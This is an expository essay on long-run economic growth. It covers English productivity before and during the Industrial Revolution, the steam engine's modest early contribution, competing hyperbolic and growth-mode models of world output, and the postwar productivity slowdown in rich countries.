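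Doubling the population would cut wages by 38% if productivity stayed the same, so if wages held steady, productivity must have risen by 62%. In the 1630s English wages and population were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity had made no lasting gain in three centuries. During the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which could not have happened without productivity growth.

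Bouscasse and colleagues allowed the start of growth to fall in any decade between 1550 and 1800, and found the 1600s the most probable. In the simplest version of their model, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 60%, and before 1680 it is 73%. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast traced English growth to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained a share of power and property became more secure. If productivity was already rising eighty years earlier, the new constitution did not begin growth, though it may have sustained it.

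The method assumes that the day wages of unskilled builders reflect what an extra worker added to output. If employers' power to underpay workers shrank slowly over the centuries, the change would appear in the estimates as productivity growth. The number of days people worked is also uncertain. When Bouscasse and colleagues added estimates that the working year lengthened greatly after the sixteenth century, their estimates of productivity growth rose to 3% a decade from 1600 and 6% a decade in the nineteenth century, but the estimated start of growth did not change.

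### The escape from land

In this model, output depends on land, labour and capital. Each input's weight is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%, and the three weights add up to one. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that before 1760 the weights were 0.54 for land and 0.23 each for labour and capital. The amount of land was fixed, so doubling both workers and capital would have raised England's output by only 38%.

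Land's weight in production is roughly the share of output paid as rent, because a landlord can charge about as much as the land adds to output. After 1760 England's workforce and capital stock grew very rapidly. If land had kept its old weight, competition for it would have driven rents up steeply. Rents rose only modestly, and Bouscasse and colleagues infer that land's weight had fallen to 0.29 by 1860, while the weights of labour and capital had risen to 0.36 and 0.35. By then, doubling both workers and capital would have raised output by 64%.

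The falling importance of land added up to half a percentage point a year to the growth of output, compared with 0.3 points from the rise in productivity growth from 2% to 5% a decade. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) puts the growth of capital between 1830 and 1856 at 3.0% a year and the growth of hours worked at 1.15%. With the weights on capital and labour from before 1760, this growth in inputs would have added about 0.95 points a year to the growth of output, about half a point less than the 1.46 it would have added with the weights of 1860.

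Bouscasse and colleagues make the same point by running their model with land's weight held constant. Estimated productivity growth after 1800 is then 16% a decade, because only a huge improvement could explain why wages rose while the population multiplied. Letting land's weight fall cuts that estimate by about two-thirds.

They attribute this to energy. In 1560 draught animals, human muscle and firewood supplied almost 90% of the energy used in England and Wales, and all three needed land for fodder, food or trees. By 1850 the country used 28 times as much energy, and 92% of it came from coal. The supply from all other sources was only two and a half times its 1560 level.

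Inventions still mattered, since someone had to invent the furnaces and engines that burned the coal. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that whether the change counts as productivity growth or as a change in the structure of the economy depends on how detailed the model is. The 5% a decade is the productivity growth that remains after allowing for the economy's weaker dependence on land. The larger change was that land, which had limited growth for millennia, no longer limited it so tightly. Some economists who expect rapid growth from AI think the same could happen to labour.

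How much productivity growth rose is less certain than the headline figures suggest. Bouscasse and colleagues chose 1810 in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution, rather than estimating the date. In a draft they presented in November 2022, they used 1760 instead, and growth rose only from 3% to 4% a decade. In the later version, the 95% range of 1–4% for the years from 1600 overlaps with the range of 3–8% for the nineteenth century.

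### Why wages stood still

Builders' real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was growing. In other wage series, the stagnation lasts some decades into the nineteenth century. Economic historians call this stagnation Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who argued in the 1840s that capitalists were taking the gains.

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the pause in wage growth to population growth. In their model, wages stay level when population growth equals productivity growth divided by the weight of land in production. For the eighteenth century, that is 2% divided by 0.54, or 3.7% a decade. England's population grew by 10.4% a decade between 1740 and 1860, from 6 million to almost 20 million.

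The same formula shows why wages eventually rose. With productivity growing by 5% a decade and land still at its old weight, the economy could have supported population growth of about 9% a decade at constant wages, a little less than England had. With land's weight down to 0.29, it could have supported 17%. These figures are rough because the formula ignores changes in interest rates and in the length of the working year, but they suggest that faster productivity growth alone would not have ended the pause in wage growth.

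Using different data, Robert Allen similarly concluded that the pause could not have happened without population growth, though in his model slow investment also held wages back.

The competing explanation is that machines took over workers' tasks. Kishtainy describes how the spinning jenny, which made yarn cheaper, at first raised weavers' wages, and how power looms later ruined hand weavers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect, and it should reduce labour's share of income. Bouscasse and colleagues find that labour's weight in the economy as a whole instead rose from 0.23 to 0.36. But their wage data come from builders, so they cannot show what happened to weavers. Displacement may well have impoverished particular trades while population growth held down the general level of wages.

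If population growth was the main cause of Engels' pause, the pause is a weak warning about AI for countries whose populations hardly grow, although what happened to the weavers is still relevant.

Population responded to wages more slowly than the simple Malthusian model implies. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague raised wages, it took between 116 and 354 years for half of the gain to disappear, depending on assumptions about working days. A Malthusian economy could therefore stay well above its old standard of living for centuries, as long as productivity kept growing a little. Bouscasse and colleagues think this may explain golden ages such as those of ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic.

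### An abrupt break or a gradual one

Clark gives the most dramatic account in *The Industrial Revolution*. He writes that efficiency growth in successful economies rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year "in the blink of an eye", and in England this seems to have happened within fifty years of 1800.

Gregory Clark measured productivity from the prices of inputs. All output ends up as somebody's wages, rent or return on capital, so if the average payment per unit of input rises after inflation, the economy must be producing more from each unit. The method needs good figures for rents and for each input's share of income, and medieval sources are poor on both. Clark's series implies that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues instead estimate that productivity was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500, and Allen estimates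 a 162% rise for agriculture alone.

They traced the gap to several causes. Clark's 2010 series contained a calculation error, corrected in 2016, that made productivity appear to drop by about a fifth between 1540 and 1550. His estimate of the change in land rents from 1250 to 1500 also changed from a 32% fall in the 2010 version to a 45% rise in the 2016 version. Clark himself had remarked that the fluctuations in his series would be "quite inexplicable" unless they were measurement error. The evidence for a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump is therefore weak, at least for 1600 to 1800.

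Charles Feinstein's 1981 growth accounts also showed a sharp break, with TFP growth rising from 0.2% a year in the late eighteenth century to 1.3% in the first three decades of the nineteenth. From the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued that Feinstein had relied on flawed estimates of national income. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who published those estimates in 1962, had corrected for inflation with an unsuitable price index, which made output seem to grow too fast. Crafts and Harley's lower figures showed a gradual acceleration instead. The series that Broadberry and his colleagues built separately from the output side broadly confirms these figures and is slightly lower for 1800 to 1830.

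The table gives TFP growth in percent a year. The periods do not match exactly, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a single rate from 1810 on.

| Estimate | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein's accounts of 1981 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Crafts (2019) | 0.05, then 0.27 after 1780 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, land's weight constant | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, land's weight falling | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

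Crafts worked from output, and Bouscasse and colleagues from wages and population, but both find productivity growth of half a percent a year or less. Agreement between such different methods is reassuring, though it depends partly on how productivity is defined. Crafts's accounts include capital and labour, weighted 0.40 and 0.60 up to 1830, but not land. If land is given the weight of 0.54 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for the years before 1760, Crafts's figures for output and inputs between 1800 and 1830 imply TFP growth of about 0.95% a year. Much of the disagreement about how fast productivity grew therefore comes from disagreement about how important land still was to production.

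In Crafts's accounts, the fastest productivity growth of the nineteenth century was 1.34% a year in 1856–1873, nearly a century after the first famous inventions.

### How little steam added before 1830

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) calculates how much the engine contributed to growth in output per worker by giving workers more steam power and by making each unit of that power cheaper to supply.

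To measure the effect of more power, he multiplied the growth of steam horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income. Between 1800 and 1830 horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income, so the contribution to growth was 0.02 percentage points a year. He measured the effect of cheaper power by the cost savings. In constant prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year to run in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Across the 9.7 million horsepower in use in 1910, the saving was 1.8% of national income, or about 0.05 percentage points a year over the forty years.

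| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total from steam (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed most to growth eighty to a hundred years after Watt's patent, and between 1830 and 1870 more of that contribution came from railways than from stationary engines. Watt's low-pressure engine was expensive to run. It burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that took the older Newcomen engine 30 pounds, and engineers reached 5 pounds only with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. Until about 1830, water wheels supplied at least as much power as steam. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

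Crafts did not count spillovers, the gains that other industries make from a new technology without paying for it. He argues that they were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other power sources. Counting them, he thinks, would probably make steam's late peak sharper. Even at that peak, steam added less to annual productivity growth than the 0.68 percentage points that computers and telecommunications equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

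Bouscasse and colleagues emphasise the steam engine in explaining why land became less important, but by Crafts's figures steam supplied only 35,000 of Britain's 170,000 horsepower in 1800. Steam can hardly have done much to free the economy from land before 1830. Coal burned for heat is a better candidate for the early decades, because coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, when there were practically no steam engines. The estimate of land's declining importance comes from rents, so it does not depend on which use of coal was responsible.

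### How long the rest of the world took

Other countries followed later. According to Broadberry, western Europe and North America had begun to emulate British industry by the late nineteenth century, and the United States had the highest income per head by the beginning of the twentieth.

Prices were part of the reason for the delay. Allen argues that British inventors responded to high wages and cheap coal by designing machines that saved labour but burned a lot of fuel. Where labour was cheap and coal expensive, these machines were not profitable until later improvements cut their running costs. Steam followed the same pattern in American manufacturing. It did not become cheaper than water power in most places until the 1850s, and did not supply more horsepower than water until the 1860s. According to figures Crafts quotes, American TFP grew 0.4% a year from 1855 to 1890 and 1.3% a year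 from 1890 to 1905.

Industrial growth reached much of the world later still. Angus Maddison estimates that Japan's income per head grew by about 0.2% a year between 1820 and 1870 and by 1.5% between 1870 and 1913, while income per head in the rest of Asia hardly grew before 1950. France and West Germany had industrialised long before the Second World War, but their productivity grew fastest after it, when they were catching up with the leaders. Crafts puts growth in output per hour from 1950 to 1973 at 4.8% a year in France and 5.8% in West Germany, compared with 3.7% in Britain, which was a record for Britain.

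World growth rose slowly because Britain produced only about a twentieth of the world's output in 1820. When British growth rose by 1.4 percentage points, the direct effect on world growth was about 0.07 points. Maddison estimates that world output grew by about 0.9% a year from 1820 to 1870, 2.1% from 1870 to 1913 and 4.9% from 1950 to 1973, its peak. Growth has since been closer to 3%. World growth peaked somewhere between 130 and 190 years after the break in Britain, counting from either 1782, when British total output accelerated, or 1822, when output per head did.

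## Has growth followed one accelerating curve or a few separate jumps?

The world economy's growth rate rose for more than a century after Britain industrialised, and it had probably risen once before, around the end of the Ice Age. Most histories treat these rises as two separate revolutions. Roodman plotted gross world product against the number of years left until 2050, using logarithmic scales on both axes, so that equal distances represent equal multiplications. The points lie close to a straight line, with only slight bends for farming and industry.

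If a single accelerating curve describes how growth works, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions were parts of one long acceleration, and growth should keep accelerating. If growth moved in separate jumps, the record is a much weaker guide to whether or when another will come.

### More people, more ideas

The case for a single curve rests on a feedback loop: more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and in a Malthusian economy higher output feeds more people. Kremer presented a short model of this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

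Output in his model is A × p^α, where A is technology and p is population. Land is fixed, so the exponent α is below one. Income per head is therefore A × p^(α−1). Kremer assumed that population always adjusts until income per head is back at the level ȳ, at which births equal deaths. Solving for population gives

p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so technology that is 1% better ends up supporting 3% more people.

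The other half of the loop is about invention. A plough can serve one farmer at a time, but the design of a plough can serve any number, so the cost of inventing it does not depend on how many people use it. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, and that each invention improves technology by a given percentage. Technology then grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two halves together gives

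growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

In this model, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. If technology instead improved at a constant percentage rate regardless of population, population would also grow at a constant rate. The model can therefore be tested by checking whether growth rates rose in proportion to population.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

Economists call growth of this kind hyperbolic. Its general form, for population or for output, is

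growth rate of y = s × y^B

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. A B of zero gives ordinary exponential growth, and a B of one gives Kremer's simple model. For any other value than zero the solution is

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s × B × t

where y₀ is the size at the start and t is the time since then. When B is positive, the right-hand side falls in a straight line and must reach zero at some date. At that date y is infinite. If the present growth rate is r, the time left is 1/(B × r).

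Doubling times give the same result without algebra. Each time y doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^B, so the next doubling takes only 2^(−B) times as long. With B at 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. With B at 0.1, each takes 93% as long, but infinitely many doublings still fit into about 15 times the length of the first. Any positive B therefore makes y infinite in a finite time, and the size of B affects only how long that takes.

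### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population spanning about two thousand years. The fit gave a B of about 1 and implied that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday.

Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that exponential growth describes a population whose members have no effect on one another. People compete, but they also cooperate and copy each other's inventions, so the size of a population affects how fast it grows. They expected farming technology to keep up with population, and warned that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports that von Foerster proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population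 that might include heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Kremer presumed that the date of 13 November 2026 was a joke.

When B is 1, population doubles every time the remaining time halves. Population was still ahead of the curve at the end of 1993, halfway between 1960 and doomsday, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. The formula has no demography in it, but IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s it did better than many professional projections.

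On von Foerster's curve, the world population was due to double again by the spring of 2010, to about 11 billion, but it was about 7 billion. When his doomsday date arrived, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the Tiroler Tageszeitung, thinks that von Foerster described the acceleration correctly but mistook a temporary demographic pattern for a universal law.

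### Kremer's regressions and the cut-off continents

Kremer tested the same relationship on a longer record, 37 intervals from 1 million BCE to the 1980s. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth 0.52 percentage points a year higher (standard error 0.03), and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. The slope was 0.54 when he dropped everything before 200 BCE, so the result did not depend on guesses about prehistoric populations. When he estimated the exponent, B, from the data, he got 1.03, or 1.22 without the last two decades, when population growth had begun to slow.

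Random errors in the ancient figures would make this pattern look weaker. If a population estimate is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth. Errors that the compilers shared are more worrying, and section 2 showed how much they copied. The fit also depends heavily on recent centuries. Population explained 92% of the variation in growth when every interval counted equally, but 62% when Kremer gave long intervals more weight.

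His other test compares regions instead of using the time series. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas from melting ice cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from each other. If people everywhere started with similar techniques and population densities, a larger region had more potential inventors and should have been further ahead when Europeans restored contact after 1492. Kremer chose the strength of the loop so that his model matched the Old World, then calculated what it implied for each of the other regions.

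| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in the model, 1500 | People per km², estimates for about 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 (set to match) | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.056 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.031 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | not calculated | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that if population had no influence, the chance of the five regions falling into exactly this order would be 1 in 120.

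Kremer's model matches the ranking of the landmasses by population density better than it matches the densities themselves. It gives the Americas about a sixth of their estimated density, and to reach the Old World's density it needs feedback between population and technology about six times as strong as in Kremer's regressions. He suggested that differences in land quality and errors in the starting population might explain part of the gap. Large landmasses also had more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which would produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect.

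### Roodman's curve with chance in it

A plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, and if growth depends on size, it changes growth for centuries afterwards. Kremer's regressions treat the shock in each interval as a separate error and leave out this after-effect. Roodman built a model that includes it. At every moment, growth is the sum of three parts:

growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B + δ + a random shock

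The constant δ stands for decay, such as lost knowledge or worn-out equipment. Because shocks feed into later growth, the model gives a range of possible histories from any starting point.

Roodman's preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It gives a B of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. Starting from output in 2019, the median year in which GWP becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. In the model, shocks can delay the explosion, but the chance that it never comes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman does not offer this near-certainty as a forecast.

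Roodman's projected takeoff date hardly depends on the ancient figures. When he scaled all of them down in proportion to their uncertainty, the median moved to 2050, and when he scaled them up it moved to 2043. Starting a million years ago instead, and using annual data after 1950, he got 2060. But in that version, 98 of 99 simulated histories starting a million years ago never took off, so either humanity was extremely lucky or the model leaves out something important. Roodman points to the Malthusian balance between income and population, which a model with a single variable cannot represent.

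### What the curve implies for the years since 2019

GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes 2^(−0.55) = 0.68 times as long as the last, so the next should take 13 years, the one after that about 9, and so on. The whole remaining series adds up to

19 × 0.683 / (1 − 0.683) ≈ 41 years

which puts infinity at about 2060. Roodman's median is 13 years earlier because his fitted curve has the economy growing faster in 2019 than it really was. Leaving out the shocks and the small decay term, 28 years to infinity means growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year, in 2019. The average over the previous 19 years was 3.7%.

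The table carries both versions forward to 2026 and compares them with growth at a steady 3%.

| Path | GWP in 2026 (2019 = 1) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Curve reaching infinity in 2047 | 1.69 | 7.8% |
| Curve reaching infinity in 2060 | 1.41 | 5.0% |
| Steady 3% growth | 1.23 | 3.0% |

World output shrank during the pandemic in 2020, rebounded in 2021 and has otherwise grown at roughly its usual 3% a year. It is only a fifth to a quarter larger than in 2019, far below both curves.

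Seven years that include a pandemic would not be enough to reject a model with random shocks, but the shortfall began much earlier. Roodman found that every observation since 1960 fell lower within the range his model gave for it than the previous observation had in its own range. World output doubled in about 14 years at the growth rates of 1950 to 1973, while the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Doublings get shorter on a hyperbolic path, but they have not done so for half a century.

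### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thought that history looked more like a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he called growth modes, than one accelerating curve. In his account, a faster mode stays a tiny part of the economy for a long time, growing at its own steady rate. Once it has outgrown everything else, the whole economy grows at that rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three such modes to a series of world output covering two million years.

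| Mode | Doubling time | Date at which it came to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

Hanson's fit includes a measure of how easily each mode of growth replaced the last. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, and the estimated transition between them is sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry, and the estimated transition is slow. This is why the industrial mode, which started centuries ago, takes over only in 2020 in the fit.

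Robin Hanson's model of three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry) missed the data by 1.7% on average, while the best hyperbolic curve missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's model fits better partly because it has more adjustable parameters. The evidence for the hunting mode is also very weak, because it depends mostly on two population figures, one of which is a 1984 estimate that is inconsistent with the area and density given for it.

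Hanson then asked how fast a fourth mode would be if the next jump resembled the earlier ones. Each mode had been more than a hundred times faster than its predecessor. Applying the past ratios to the industrial mode gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and he thought such a transition possible within a century. The estimate extrapolates from three ratios, one of which compares growth among human hunters with the growth of animal brains over half a billion years. When he used a slightly different model with four modes, the same method gave a range of about three weeks to four years.

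Recent growth is also a test of Hanson's fit. In his model, the farming and industrial modes contribute equally in 2020, so the world economy should have been growing that year at a rate halfway between farming's 0.08% and industry's 11%, or about 5.5%. Even without the pandemic, it was growing by about 3%. His industrial mode was too fast, though he could not have known this because his series ended at 2000.

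### How much the early figures can support

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, compared two views of long-run growth. The first is that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. The second is that it changed once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He found almost nothing in the earlier record to favour the first view. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thought the best archaeological data were weakly at odds with steady acceleration, and he suspected that Kremer's model exaggerates how much innovation contributed to early growth.

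Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with much of this in the discussion under the essay, but he accepted that the apparent speed-up within the farming era depends heavily on the population estimate for a single date. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in year 1 and 545 million in 1600. This implies growth of 0.037% a year before year 1 and 0.073% after it, about twice as fast. If the population in year 1 was 255 million, one and a half times Kremer's estimate, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.047%. An error of that size is well within the HYDE database's uncertainty range.

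Christiano thought a single curve was the better starting assumption, because a model with several separate periods has more numbers to adjust and so should fit better even if it is wrong. Growth after 1500, the best-documented part of the record, also looks like continuous acceleration. Garfinkel answered that foragers, farmers and industrial societies differ so much in energy, transport, education and institutions that one equation for all of them would be surprising. He also fitted the growth equation to population up to 1700 and estimated B at anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which is plain exponential growth, and its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55. The figures before 1700 therefore cannot settle the question, and most of the evidence for a positive B comes from the acceleration after 1700, which both sides accept.

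Roodman had already found that output during the first century of industrialisation was high compared with what his model predicted from earlier data alone. In his reply to Garfinkel, he reported that the model, when fitted to data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, gives a probability of only about 0.1 to output as high as it was in 1820. He conceded that growth may well have sped up in episodes, and that these may all be in the past.

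Roodman still maintained his larger point. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, but Roodman answered that the important question is whether B is above zero, because any positive value leads to an explosion. He also objected that verbal comparisons of models rarely state how large the errors around each curve should be, so nobody can tell which model fits better. Finally, he noted that replacing the curve with jumps does not rule out an explosion, because if each of Hanson's growth modes led to a faster one, the modes would arrive closer and closer together and converge on a single date.

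### Equal steps instead of equal percentages

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) argues that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by a constant amount each year, rather than by the constant percentage that exponential growth implies. If American TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but about 1.25% forty years later, when TFP had doubled. On this view, productivity growth has slowed because the same yearly gain is a smaller percentage of a larger total.

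For earlier centuries he adjusted British GDP per head to approximate TFP and joined it to American TFP in 1930. He found no growth before 1650 and then three periods of growth, each with larger steps than the last. The growth rates in the table follow from his step sizes.

| Start of stretch | TFP at start (1930 = 1) | Yearly step | Growth rate at start | Growth rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
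| 1650 | 0.3 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830 | 0.5 | 0.0046 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930 | 1 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.9% (2020) |

The first two dates resemble the two accelerations in British output per head that Crafts and Mills described. They are less secure than the third, because Philippon did not formally test the long-run data and had no figures for hours worked. He acknowledged that longer working hours may explain some of the growth after 1650. A formal test on American data alone finds a break around 1933. His long series shows a ninefold rise in step size at 1930, but the change of country probably explains part of it. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) shows the American step rising from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950 (with 1890 set to 1), a 3.5-fold increase.

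Jones and colleagues used forecasts to test whether productivity grows exponentially or in equal steps. For each year from 1900, they used the data up to that point to forecast total factor productivity ten years ahead under both models, then updated the probability of each model according to how accurate its forecasts had been. They initially gave exponential growth a 90% probability. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, but by the end of the data in 2022 almost all the probability had moved to equal steps. The result was the same for most of the 23 countries in their international sample, and for Taiwan and South Korea during their years of very fast growth. China's record was ambiguous.

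This is strong evidence against steady exponential growth since the Second World War. It does less to settle the dispute about the long run, because the comparison did not include a hyperbolic curve and the model of equal steps does not explain the jumps between periods.

Equal steps in technology do not by themselves rule out hyperbolic growth in the past. Kremer considered a case where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. In a Malthusian economy, the population growth rate would still rise roughly in proportion to the two-thirds power of population, because more people would produce more inventions each year. But the yearly steps in technology should then have grown with population. World population roughly quadrupled between 1930 and 2020, while Philippon's yearly steps stayed the same size.

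### How falling birth rates cut the loop

The loop works only if higher output leads to more people. For most of history it did, but that stopped within about a lifetime. Women had 4.97 children on average in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20, according to UN figures that Roodman quotes. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now about 1% or less. The UN projects that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

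The fuller version of Kremer's model includes this end to the acceleration. In it, population takes time to respond to income. Population growth rises with income up to some level, then falls because time becomes more valuable and parents choose to have fewer children and educate them longer. As population rises, technology improves faster and faster, and income per head creeps up because population never quite catches up. Eventually technology outpaces even the fastest growth that population can reach. Income per head then climbs more quickly, passes the turning point and brings population growth down. On this account, rising income ended the acceleration, without famine or a shortage of land.

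How technology grows afterwards depends on whether earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If each inventor always adds the same percentage to technology, a constant population produces a constant growth rate. If the same percentage gain becomes harder to achieve as technology advances, growth in technology eventually becomes proportional to growth in population. Kremer found one set of parameter values that matches both ancient population and modern productivity, and with those values technology grows twice as fast as population in the long run. Technology would then eventually stop growing if population did, unless a growing share of people moved into research.

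The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, called this the cancellation of the singularity, where the curve reaches infinity. He noted that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers without the need for births.

### Another break under each account

The accounts disagree about the present as well as the future, and the present can be checked.

| Account | Growth it implies around 2020 | What it implies about another break |
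|---|---|---|
| One hyperbolic curve (Roodman's fit) | World output 6.5% a year and rising | Growth without limit around 2047 |
| People-and-ideas loop with falling birth rates | Slowing as population growth slows | None, unless something other than births adds inventors |
| Sequence of growth modes | World output about 5.5% a year | A new mode with output doubling in weeks, perhaps within a century |
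| One transition around the Industrial Revolution | No particular figure | The earlier record gives little reason to expect one |
| Equal steps with occasional jumps | TFP about 0.9% a year in the leading economy, and falling | Possible at any time, with no way to date it |

Under Philippon's account, another jump like the one in the 1930s would multiply the amount added to TFP each year by between three and a half and nine. American TFP growth would rise from 0.9% to between 3% and 8% a year, then decline again as the level of TFP rose. The jumps in his series came 180 and 100 years apart, and two intervals are too few to tell whether another jump is overdue.

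World growth of about 3% a year counts against the curve and against Hanson's fitted numbers. It counts less against the loop, which needs only one change in behaviour, falling birth rates, to explain both the long acceleration and its end. The loop with this change is therefore probably the best of the five explanations, though the evidence for its early part is poor.

Roodman does not take the curve's prediction of infinite output literally. In one of his simulations, economic activity wears down natural resources, and output soars and then collapses to nothing. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the steady growth of the last two centuries suggests. In his reply to Garfinkel he went further, arguing that anyone who gives the curve even a little weight should assign higher odds to extreme outcomes, because a small chance of infinite output makes expected output infinite.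 By the same reasoning, someone in 1960 who gave von Foerster's curve a 1% chance of being right would have had to expect an infinite population in November 2026, although the fall in birth rates that prevented it was only a few years away.

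## Why has growth in the richest countries not sped up since 1945?

Falling birth rates ended the long acceleration in world population, but the richest countries employed far more scientists and engineers after 1945 than before, and their firms adopted computers, industrial robots and the internet. If more inventors produce faster growth, as Kremer's model implies, their growth should have sped up. In the United States, however, growth in output per hour worked fell from 2.8% a year between 1948 and 1960 to 1.4% a year between 2005 and 2018.

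### Two slowdowns and one revival

Output per hour rises when workers have more capital to work with (capital deepening), when they become more skilled or experienced, or when total factor productivity (TFP) rises. The Bureau of Labor Statistics splits American growth in output per hour into these three parts, in percent a year. The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Period | From TFP | From capital deepening | From skills and experience | Output per hour |
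|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1960–73 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 1973–81 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1981–97 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 2005–18 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Changes in TFP growth caused most of the swings. TFP growth stopped after 1973, returned for about eight years around the turn of the century, and then fell by three-quarters. Capital deepening also rose and fell with the revival, which it had not done in earlier booms. The Bureau estimates that the slowdown after 2005 cost American business $10.9 trillion in output, or $95,000 per worker. Output per hour has since grown faster, at about 2.2% a year from mid-2022, according to the economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026).

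US growth in output per head varied less than growth in output per hour. Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* gives rates for output per head of 2.50% a year for 1950–73, 1.82% for 1973–95 and 2.13% for 1995–2007. Jones notes elsewhere that the share of Americans in work rose from about 55% in 1950 to about 62%, mainly because more women took jobs, and that this supported output per head while output per hour was growing slowly.

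Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls the postwar boom notable because it did not depend on a new invention. Gordon and Sayed (2019), in *The Industry Anatomy of the Transatlantic Productivity Growth Slowdown*, argue that industry was still exploiting technology from the first half of the century. The American slowdown in productivity growth after 1972 occurred entirely in industries that produce goods. Because the older technologies had mostly benefited those industries, Gordon and Sayed take this as a sign that the gains from them were running out.

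### Catch-up in Europe and Japan

Output per hour grew much faster in Western Europe than in the United States after the war, but European growth later slowed. Gordon and Sayed estimate that output per hour grew 4.7% a year in 1950–72 in the fifteen countries that made up the European Union before 2004, against 2.7% in the United States. The European rate fell to 2.0% in 1972–2005 and 0.8% in 2005–17.

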